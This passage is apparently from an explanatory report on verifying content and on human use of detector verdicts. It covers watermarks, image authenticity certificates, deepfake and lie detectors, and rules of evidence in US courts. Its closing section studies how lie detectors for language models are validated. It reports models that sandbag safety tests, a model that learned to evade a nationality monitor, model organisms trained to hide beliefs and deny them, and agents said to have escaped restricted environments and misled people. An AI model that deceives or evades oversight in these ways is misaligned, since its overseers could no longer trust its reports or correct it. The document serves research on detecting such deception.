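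Signatures are less robust to editing than green-list watermarks. One signature takes up more than 1,000 tokens, and at least one must remain complete and unedited. Because each bit depends on all the signed text before it, changing one word near the start of a signature usually destroys it. The strictest green-list watermark, by contrast, can survive changes to 200 of 1,000 tokens. A review of 25 sentences would probably be too short to hold even one signature.

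Later work has not removed this trade-off. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses signatures that stay valid when a text changes slightly, and lets the designer give up some protection against forgery for more robustness. The two goals conflict because a signature that stays valid after small edits also stays valid after harmful ones, such as adding "not" to a sentence.

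Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. As a compromise, they propose giving ordinary watermarks two keys that each account for half of the signal. The provider publishes a detector for one half and keeps the other key secret. A forger who uses the public detector strengthens only the public half, and the provider can usually detect the imbalance. An editor could then run a first check alone but would still need the provider to rule out forgery.

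Another approach keeps the whole key secret but makes the provider prove that it ran the check correctly. According to *DHMark* (2026), a system called PVMark does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The editor would no longer have to trust the provider to report the result honestly, but the proof would not show that the detector's error rate is low.

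*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robust, unforgeable and publicly verifiable image watermark can exist if certain components do. The design signs a numerical description of the picture and hides the signature and description in the image. A checker verifies the signature and confirms that the description still fits the picture. The design requires that nobody can make two different pictures produce the same description, and current networks fail badly at that. One network's AUROC for telling altered copies of a picture from different pictures fell from 0.986 to 0.057 after tiny deliberate changes to the pixels. An attacker could therefore attach a genuine signature to a different picture.

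### Trying to reproduce the image

Both designs need someone to act when the content is made. If a newsroom receives an image without a record or watermark, it can only examine the image itself. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* that ordinary detectors are becoming less reliable at this. They tested twenty detectors against ten image generators, using 100 authentic and 100 generated images for each pairing. They report that the best available detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026.

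Their full table of results does not support so steep a fall. FerretNet, a detector from 2025, scored 98% and 99.5% on the two generators from 2026 but did no better than guessing on the one from 2022. Another detector, PROBE, scored 99.5% on the 2022 generator but was close to guessing on the newest ones. D3, the most consistent detector, scored between 76% and 98.5%. Someone who doesn't know which generator made an image therefore can't know which detector to use.

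In a separate test, Hashmi and colleagues altered 2,000 images in ways people would hardly notice, designing the changes to mislead each detector. Every detector's accuracy fell below 2%.

They add that a generator can sometimes reproduce a real photograph exactly, so the pixels alone cannot always show where an image came from. Their method, like AEROBLADE, therefore tests whether known generators can reproduce the image. If one can, the method gives no verdict and shows the copy as the reason. If none can, it certifies the image as authentic relative to those generators.

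The defender, such as a newsroom or a platform, first prepares a threshold for each generator:

1. Generate a set of images with it, and try to reproduce each one.
2. Give each image an authenticity score between 0 and 1, which is low when the copy is faithful.
3. Set the threshold so that only 1% of these generated images score above it, much as a conformal threshold does for human texts.
4. Alter the same images slightly to raise their scores as far as possible, and set a stricter threshold from the results, for use against people who try to cheat.

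To judge a new image, the software gives the generator a caption of the image and runs the generation process backwards to find the random noise from which the generator could have produced it. It then runs the process forwards to make the copy. If the score is below the threshold for any generator, the software abstains and returns the copy and that generator's name. If the image passes every threshold, the software issues a certificate that lists the generators, thresholds and date.

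The score combines four measures of similarity between image and copy. PSNR compares pixels, SSIM compares structure, LPIPS measures how different two images look to a neural network, and the CLIP measure compares what they depict. The fitted formula is

s = 8.066 × CLIP + 1.380 × SSIM − 4.058 × (1 − LPIPS) − 0.018 × PSNR

score = 1 / (1 + e^(0.9s))

The average similarities that Hashmi and colleagues report give these results:

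| | CLIP | SSIM | 1 − LPIPS | PSNR | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 0.967 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 23.7 | 4.61 | 0.015 |
| Authentic images | 0.929 | 0.604 | 0.913 | 22.0 | 4.23 | 0.022 |

Authentic images score higher, but the threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2024 generator, is 0.0365, and an authentic image with average similarities scores well below that. The method therefore keeps its error rate low by abstaining on most authentic images.

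### What a certificate and an abstention are worth

Hashmi and colleagues collected 3,000 images from Reddit to estimate how many their method could certify. 1,116 images passed at the threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, but only 55 to 79 passed at the thresholds for four newer generator configurations. They conclude that each new generator shrinks the set of images that anyone can certify.

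That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The researchers reproduced the Reddit images only with Stable Diffusion 3 and applied all five thresholds to that one set of scores. They did not test which images the 2022 generator could reproduce. That generator's threshold is only 0.015, and a generated image with the average similarities in the table would barely pass it, so many of the 1,116 certificates might have been worthless. Nobody knows how many of the Reddit images were authentic, and "ai_art" was one of the search categories.

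The newer thresholds give a better idea of how far to trust a certificate today. About 2% of the Reddit images passed them. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 authentic and 1,000 generated images, and the method certifies 2% of the authentic ones and 1% of the generated ones. The method issues 20 correct certificates and 10 wrong ones, so a third are wrong. A certificate would only double the odds that an image is authentic. The true figures for news photographs could be better or worse, but a 1% error rate is not impressive when the method certifies so few authentic images.

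The 1% also covers only generators that the defender can run backwards, which requires access to their weights. An image from a private generator might pass every threshold because none of the tested generators can imitate it. The stricter threshold covers only the kinds of alteration used to set it. In tests, crops, compression, text overlays and other common edits did not push generated images past it. The researchers warn that combining several images or taking a screenshot might, because this can add details that the generators can't reproduce. When a new generator appears, the defender has to set a threshold for it and recheck old certificates, and may have to revoke some. Checking an image against one generator takes about 12 seconds, which is acceptable for a disputed news photograph but too slow for checking everything uploaded to a platform.

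When the software abstains, it gives people a copy of the suspect image to look at, but they can easily read too much into it. The software made the copy from the suspect image, so a faithful copy shows that the generator can produce something very similar, but not that anyone could have produced the picture without already having it. The copy may also look less similar than the score implies, because the formula gives most weight to what the images depict and almost none to matching pixels. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph could present the copy as proof of fakery, even though the software would abstain on most authentic images too.

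### What remains to be trusted

| Evidence | What anyone can confirm | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Valid C2PA record | The file has not changed since a listed signer signed it | The signer's honesty, the security of the signing device, and the list of signers |
| Public-key watermark | Someone with the provider's secret key marked this passage | That the public key is the provider's, and that the provider kept its secret key safe and marked only its model's output |
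| Copy of the image | A named generator can produce something this similar | That the similarity score is a sensible measure |
| Certificate of authenticity | The listed generators failed to reproduce the image closely enough | That the error rate applies to this image, and that no other generator made it |

Relying on C2PA records requires the most familiar kind of trust, since people already decide whether to believe a newspaper or a photographer. Public-key watermarks require less trust in anyone's word, but they work only for long, unedited text from providers that use them. A certificate of authenticity requires people to trust an error rate, just as an ordinary detector does.

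None of this evidence would show whether the journal's 240 flags are correct. The reviews are probably too short for public-key watermarks, and trying to reproduce them would lead to constant abstentions, because a language model can easily produce an ordinary review. Signed records would be more useful to the journal for the photographs in manuscripts. If a laboratory's camera signs each image as it is taken, an editor can confirm that the published version is the one the camera recorded. The editor would still have to trust the authors about what was in front of the lens.

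## How people use a verdict, and what may follow from it

The journal's editors still have to decide what to do about 240 flags that they cannot confirm. They could rely on the detector too much or too little. In experiments with deepfake and lie detectors, people have done both, sometimes within the same study.

### Following a model into its mistakes

For *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) set up a website where people judged ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. In the main experiment, 304 paid participants and 9,188 visitors moved a slider to show how sure they were that a video was real or fake. The site then showed the probability given by a model that had won a contest with $1 million in prizes, and let them adjust the slider.

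The paid participants' accuracy rose from 66% on their first judgement to 73% on their second. The model was right about 80% of the same 50 videos, so they would have done better by copying it. They typically spent three seconds on the second judgement and left the slider where it was about three quarters of the time. The average of everyone's second judgements outperformed both the model and the average of their first judgements.

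When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction made participants less accurate. It gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% probability of being a deepfake, and the share of participants with the right answer fell from 56% to 34%. It gave a fake video of Vladimir Putin 8%, and the share fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognize swapped faces, whereas these videos had altered lip movements. Participants had other grounds for doubt, such as whether Putin would make such a speech in English. But they could not tell from a score of 2% whether the detector's training covered that kind of video.

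### Who accuses, and when

Calling a person a liar hurts them, which isn't always true of calling a video fake. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a classifier on 1,536 of these statements. The classifier was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

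Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, knowing that half were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and the writer could lose a bonus if they called the statement a lie. The researchers split these judges into four groups of 510. One had no software, one saw its verdict automatically, and one could buy the verdict for £0.05. The remaining group could ask for the verdict but never received it. The published percentages give these counts for the first three groups, and for a group that always followed the software:

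| | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 |
| Always following the software | 326 | 206 | 120 |

When all the judges saw the software's verdict, they made 54 more correct accusations and only three more false ones. They were still far more cautious than the software about accusing people, so they spared many honest writers but left 161 of the 255 lies unchallenged.

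Selling the verdict led to more false accusations. Of the people who bought it and saw that the software had flagged the statement, 85% made an accusation, compared with 40% of those who were shown the same verdict without asking. The buyers were probably not much more inclined to accuse people to begin with. Among judges who asked for a verdict and didn't get one, 28% accused the writer, compared with 21% of those who didn't ask, and the difference could be chance. When everyone saw the verdict, 30% of all judges made an accusation. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that one would expect about this rate if roughly three in ten people follow the software closely and the rest ignore it. An editor who chooses to scan a suspicious review may well resemble the buyers.

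People also resist accusations from accurate software. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an invented AI's verdicts on statements about events such as car accidents and operations. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50, a confident "lie", to +50, a confident "true", and participants answered on the same scale. When the more accurate AI judged a statement a lie, participants' answers were on average 17 points closer to "true" than its verdict, but when it judged a statement true, their answers were only 3 points closer to "lie". The more confident the accusation, the further their answers were from it.

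This made them less accurate. The AI's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the participants' final answers. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance once people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

The finding about confidence is harder to interpret and less firm than the loss of accuracy. Someone who answered +15 to every statement would be 20 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 60 points from a confident one at −45, without reacting to the AI's confidence. Either way, people did not learn from the displayed confidence level when to rely on the software, and with the Kim and Putin videos it seems to have misled them.

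### Why experience doesn't correct this

People in these experiments could not tell which verdicts were wrong, so how far they followed a verdict depended on other things, such as how unpleasant it felt to accuse someone and how they rated their own ability. In Loconte and colleagues' study, people who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its verdicts.

With most tools, experience would gradually correct such habits. A gardener who relies on a weather forecast finds out the next day whether it rained. The editors would learn much less by writing to the flagged reviewers. Suppose 95% of reviewers who did not use AI deny using it, and so do 80% of those who did. A denial then lowers the probability that a flagged review is AI-written only from 93% to 91%.

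The feedback editors do get is one-sided, because a writer who is wrongly flagged can rarely produce anything as conclusive as a confession. If 20 reviewers confess, the editors have 20 confirmed successes and no confirmed mistakes, and they would have the same record whether 18 or 100 of the other flags were wrong. Public admissions can have a similar effect. Columbia Journalism Review reports that journalists writing for several publications, including the *New York Times* and *Fortune*, admitted within a year to using generative AI.

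The best substitute is the set of archived reviews that the journal mixes into its submissions. If editors regularly see which of these reviews the detector misclassified, they get feedback on its accuracy, at least for older writing.

### What flags have led to

A public accusation may not settle whether a writer used AI, as a dispute over three opinion pieces in the *Wall Street Journal* shows. Requarth reports in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that a research paper from Pangram had identified all three as AI-generated. But when the journalist James Taranto ran them through Pangram's website, it rated Blum's piece 100% human, Spencer's 44% AI and Saphier's 100% AI. The researchers' database listed Blum's and Saphier's as "mixed" and only Spencer's as AI. Spencer denied using AI, but had circulated drafts among friends. Blum used ChatGPT to check grammar and denied pasting in its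 output.

Pangram's inconsistent results are a good reason not to accuse Blum, but Taranto goes too far in concluding that they discredit any accusation based on Pangram. A detector can have a low error rate overall and still give unstable results on some texts, and the company may have changed its software between the scans. Outsiders cannot check the writers' accounts of how they work either, although Spencer's friends could presumably confirm that they had seen drafts.

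Other newspapers have handled doubts differently. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that readers questioned a guest column in the *Financial Times*, which forbids AI in the writing process. The newspaper acknowledged that AI had helped to shorten the column and added a note to it. Readers got an answer because someone who knew the facts disclosed them. When Pangram flagged 17 guest articles in the *Washington Post* as partly or wholly AI-written, a spokesperson cited the rule that guest writers must confirm they have not used AI, but did not comment on the articles.

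Some schools use a flag only to start a conversation with the student, who can explain how they wrote the essay before anyone decides anything. The Broward school district, which has more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin's detector, and the district's director of innovative learning says the tool helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading" (Michigan Public, 2025). Turnitin warns that scores of 20% or lower are less reliable, and that its detector should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

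The chairs of the NeurIPS track went much further and rejected papers outright on the detector's verdict. Their test on 159 older papers produced no false rejections. By the rule of three, the false rejection rate could still be almost 2%, but it is probably much lower because none of those papers came close to the threshold. An author who had written a rejected paper without AI could hardly have proved it from the text.

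Newsrooms that check images and recordings can usually look for other evidence. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, recommends using detectors for an initial check, followed by traditional verification. It cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. A reporter can still ask who took a picture and whether other people saw the event. Peer reviews are harder to check this way because usually nobody else sees them being written.

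### Machine verdicts in US courts

Courts have long dealt with evidence that jurors cannot check. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to come from reliable methods, and the other side can cross-examine the expert. The rule also covers experts who rely on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output presented by a witness who ran the program without understanding it.

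The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, released a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap, and revised it in May 2026. Under the revised draft, anyone offering such output without an expert witness would have to show that it comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. This would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate.

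The draft note also lists what judges should consider, including:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the output

Under the note, a court should usually find that a system's reliability has not been shown if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. The party offering the output could overcome this by having an expert explain the training and show, for example through validation studies, that errors are rare. Courts can therefore trust a system whose workings they cannot inspect, on much the same conditions as the journal's editors.

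None of this is in force. The committee decided in May 2026 to study the revised rule further instead of publishing it for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid concerns about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

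When a recording is suspected of being a deepfake, the party offering it currently needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, such as testimony from someone who knows what it shows. The committee sees no need to change this standard yet, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with deepfake issues. That number is weak evidence that fakes are rare, because judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed.

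A case in Texas shows how a fabrication can go unnoticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed it.

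### Dismissing real evidence as fake

When people know that convincing fakes exist, they may stop believing genuine recordings. Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can exploit this doubt by calling the recording fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) that would make this harder. A party who calls a recording an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft does not specify whether a detector's flag would be enough for the first step. Courts should give a flag little weight at that step unless the challenging party also supplies the detector's error rate on similar recordings.

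Courts already have some protection against vaguer attacks on evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer had argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

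Outside court, a politician can call a recording a deepfake without a judge demanding evidence, and detectors can make the claim look scientific. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, someone who tries all ten on a genuine recording has a 40% chance of getting at least one flag. A newsroom should therefore ask which detectors the person tried, and publish all the results or none.

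Angry audiences may also be more receptive to such claims. Groh and colleagues used a writing exercise to make some participants angry about something unrelated, and these participants were about 5 percentage points less accurate on real videos. The result was barely statistically significant, and anger had no clear effect on overall accuracy.

### Should a strong detector be enough?

The case for acting on flags is stronger than critics of detectors often admit. The alternative at many journals is an editor's hunch, which has an unknown error rate, while the best commercial detector had near-zero error rates in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. If a journal never acts on flags, its ban on AI reviews restrains only people who would have obeyed it anyway. Asking a person to approve each verdict can also make decisions less accurate, as it did when participants in a study by Loconte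 and colleagues overruled an accurate AI.

The main objection to using any detector as sole proof is that it can have a low average error rate and still often be wrong about a particular person. Detectors can give wrong verdicts with high confidence on unfamiliar kinds of material, as with the Kim and Putin videos, and a person whose style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly. The accused cannot rebut a score by pointing to anything in the text, and the editors may never learn that they were wrong.

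A flag from a strong detector is enough to justify investigating someone, but punishing them should require evidence that does not come from the detector. An editor who rereads the review and agrees with the detector has not supplied such evidence, unless that editor has passed a blind test.

### Matching the consequence to the error rate

Counting AI reviews across the journal needs no decision about individuals, so nobody has to see the names.

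Anything that affects a reviewer requires a minimum probability that the flag is right. If acting against an innocent person is k times as bad as missing an AI review, the editors should act only when that probability exceeds k/(k + 1). They have to choose k themselves, but plausible values might be:

| Consequence | k | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how the person wrote the review | 1 | 50% |
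| Setting the review aside and finding another reviewer | 3 | 75% |
| Not inviting the person to review again | 20 | 95% |
| Reporting the person to their employer | 200 | 99.5% |

An average flag has a 93% chance of being right, which justifies the first two steps. In the earlier example, a flag together with a citation to a nonexistent paper brought the chance to 99%, which would justify no longer inviting the reviewer but not reporting them to their employer. At a journal where AI wrote only 1% of reviews, an average flag has a 48% chance of being right, which would not quite justify even a question.

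Drafts are the most obvious further evidence, but some are easier to fake than others. Suppose 60% of honest reviewers can produce an edit history that fits the final text, and 10% of AI users can fake one. Producing a history lowers the probability that AI wrote the review from 93% to 68%. If only 2% of AI users can fake one, the probability falls to 30%, so the editors should prefer records that are hard to fabricate, such as a word processor's own log of changes. Failing to produce a history raises the probability only to about 97% in either case, because many honest reviewers don't keep one.

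To learn how many honest reviewers keep such records, the editors can send the same request to a random sample of unflagged reviewers, most of whom will have written their own reviews. This also makes the request less of an accusation. Reviewers who know in advance that they may have to show their drafts can turn on version history.

### Appeals

An appeal does little for the accused if the journal only runs the same detector again. The same version will probably make the same mistake, and if a new version gives a different result, that would not show which result was right. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and consider evidence other than the score, and the journal should have to prove its case.

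The accused needs enough information to contest the flag. The journal should disclose the detector's version, the score, the threshold, and the error rate it measured on similar reviews, including those by second-language writers if the accused is one. It should also offer to run the detector on the person's reviews from before ChatGPT. If the detector flags those too, the journal should drop the case unless it has other strong evidence. People who can't produce drafts could offer notes, messages to colleagues about the manuscript, or to discuss why they made particular criticisms. That discussion would be better evidence that they read the paper than that they wrote the review.

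Appeals also give the editors some of the feedback they otherwise lack, so the journal should record each outcome and look for patterns, such as several successful appeals from the same country. It should treat the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of false flags, because some innocent reviewers will have kept no drafts and others won't think an appeal is worth the trouble.

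## Validating lie detectors for AI systems without known lies

Researchers who test lie detectors for language models have no archive like the journal's. They need statements that a model believed were false when it made them, and statements that it made sincerely. They can easily collect false statements, but showing what the model believed when it made them is much harder.

### How the detectors work

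A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

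Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If there were only three activations, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = 0, the total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. Training sets the weights from examples labelled honest or dishonest, so a probe also learns any mistakes in the labels.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four detectors:

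- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from simple factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Its score for an answer is the average over all the answer's tokens.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is new. The tester asks the model "did you lie in the last message?", and the probe scores the activations at the model's yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspect statement. It records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" each time and looks for a pattern in the 50 numbers.
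- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). It grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a flag.

The Did-You-Lie probe doesn't have to rely on the model answering truthfully when asked whether it lied, because its training examples include both lies that the model confessed to and lies that it stood by.

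### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has the labelled examples needed to test detectors on the most dangerous cases. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test because it reasons that this will get it deployed. They describe three other kinds of behaviour that can look the same in a transcript.

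A conditioned reflex can look like a lie. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. Perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door, and has no idea what its owner believes. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. A model that summarised loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, but the summaries don't show whether it planned this or just picked up a habit.

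A model that says something false may also be role-playing, and if it treats the scene as fiction, it may be no more a liar than an actor is. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, tells the model that it is a secret service agent who has covered up an incident at a secure facility, and then has the president ask whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

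A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The plain statement therefore seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be false but sincere.

If a test set contains many such cases, its results are hard to interpret. A detector that responds only to strategic deception would miss most of the supposed lies and look useless. Another might flag them all by responding to the style of fiction, then miss a model that was actually deceiving its developers.

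### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and find each of them useful but insufficient.

Researchers can ignore intent and look for any statement the model believes is false. Such statements are easier to elicit, and a model that deceives people by telling them falsehoods must make some. But reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs still make these statements hard to label, because the label depends on what the model believed.

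Researchers can instead take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. However, this method labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down, so it can't show whether a detector catches unwritten deception. It may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

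A third option is to train a known belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that all treat it as true. This works for some beliefs and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief. If they also train the model to hide it, they can no longer check by asking. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

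Researchers can also study models in real use, where an agent's actions may contradict its words. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since escaped from restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. These incidents are the best material so far for testing lie detectors. But Lindsey notes that investigations of them often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is what a lie detector is supposed to reveal.

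Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that without real examples of strategic lies nobody could tell whether it worked, and that a company would need evidence that it works before delaying a product because of a flag.

The argument is convincing for strategic deception. It is weaker against detectors of plain falsehoods, because researchers can sometimes establish fairly well that a model holds a particular belief, as they tried to do in the next experiment.

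### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues call any statement that a model believes to be false a lie, whatever its purpose. They asked whether existing model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault, lie even in this broad sense. They found limited evidence in seven families of model organisms that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. The developers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

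Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama about four odd behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model confesses to things it doesn't do, its false denials may also be mistakes rather than lies.

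Labels in other test sets can also be wrong. One set counts a model as lying if it answers a question correctly under neutral wording but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers, and it disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, though the checker may have made mistakes too.

They therefore built 13 organisms by training each of seven hidden behaviours into one or both of two Qwen models. One organism deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and another makes up citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions describing it and had the base model follow them while answering about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the base model on the rest, including the written reasoning.

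For example, one model organism believes that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information.

Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because the models had been trained on that reasoning, they could have been reciting it, so the researchers also tried new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as hedge fund interview puzzles. This is good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples,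 but not that they were active during every denial.

For comparison, the researchers also told 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The trained lies were much harder to detect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.50. The medians were:

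| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies. In the results for individual models, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies by the two Qwen base models, so its score may have fallen more than the table suggests.

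The detectors failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so the training seems to have caused its failure.

The Apollo probe does poorly partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means lies usually score higher than honest answers. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, compared with the probe's 0.52. But the researchers set the threshold using ordinary chatbot answers, as a developer without known lies would have to, and it didn't suit these models.

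The Apollo probe's best-known result also depended on a threshold that appears to have been set wrongly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores pooled from all the honest calibration answers. It should have averaged the scores within each answer first, because the 1% was supposed to be a share of answers. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test and missed 26.8%, compared with the at most 4% implied by the original result.

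### Verifying a belief is already lie detection

To label a denial as a lie, testers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is what a lie detector is meant to detect. They can therefore use only lies that some method has already exposed, and this tends to make detectors look better than they are. The problem is close to the regress that Collins described for gravitational waves.

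Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals its true belief in 60 of them. The testers keep only those 60. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of them, so its measured catch rate is 90%. If the reasoning for the other 40 contains no evidence of lying, the judge's real catch rate is 54%. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's score of 0.82 partly reflects this kind of selection. The selection may also inflate probes' scores if beliefs written in the reasoning are easier to detect in the activations, but nobody knows by how much.

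Testers can make the validation less circular by confirming the belief in one setting, such as the French translation, and running the detector in another, such as the denial. They must then assume that the model still holds the belief when it makes the denial. That seems reasonable for a belief about the user's gender, but less so for a goal that a model might pursue only in certain situations.

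How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, the detector is one of several tools for finding problems, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a particular hidden goal.

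Suppose auditors think there is a 30% chance that a model has such a goal, and the model denies it. Their detector catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest denials, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it doesn't flag the denial, the probability that the model has the goal falls only to 19%. Getting that below 5% would require a detector that misses no more than about 12% of lies, even if it flagged just 1% of honest denials. That miss rate would also have to hold for a kind of lie that no tester has had an example of. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

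### Better probes, same definition problem

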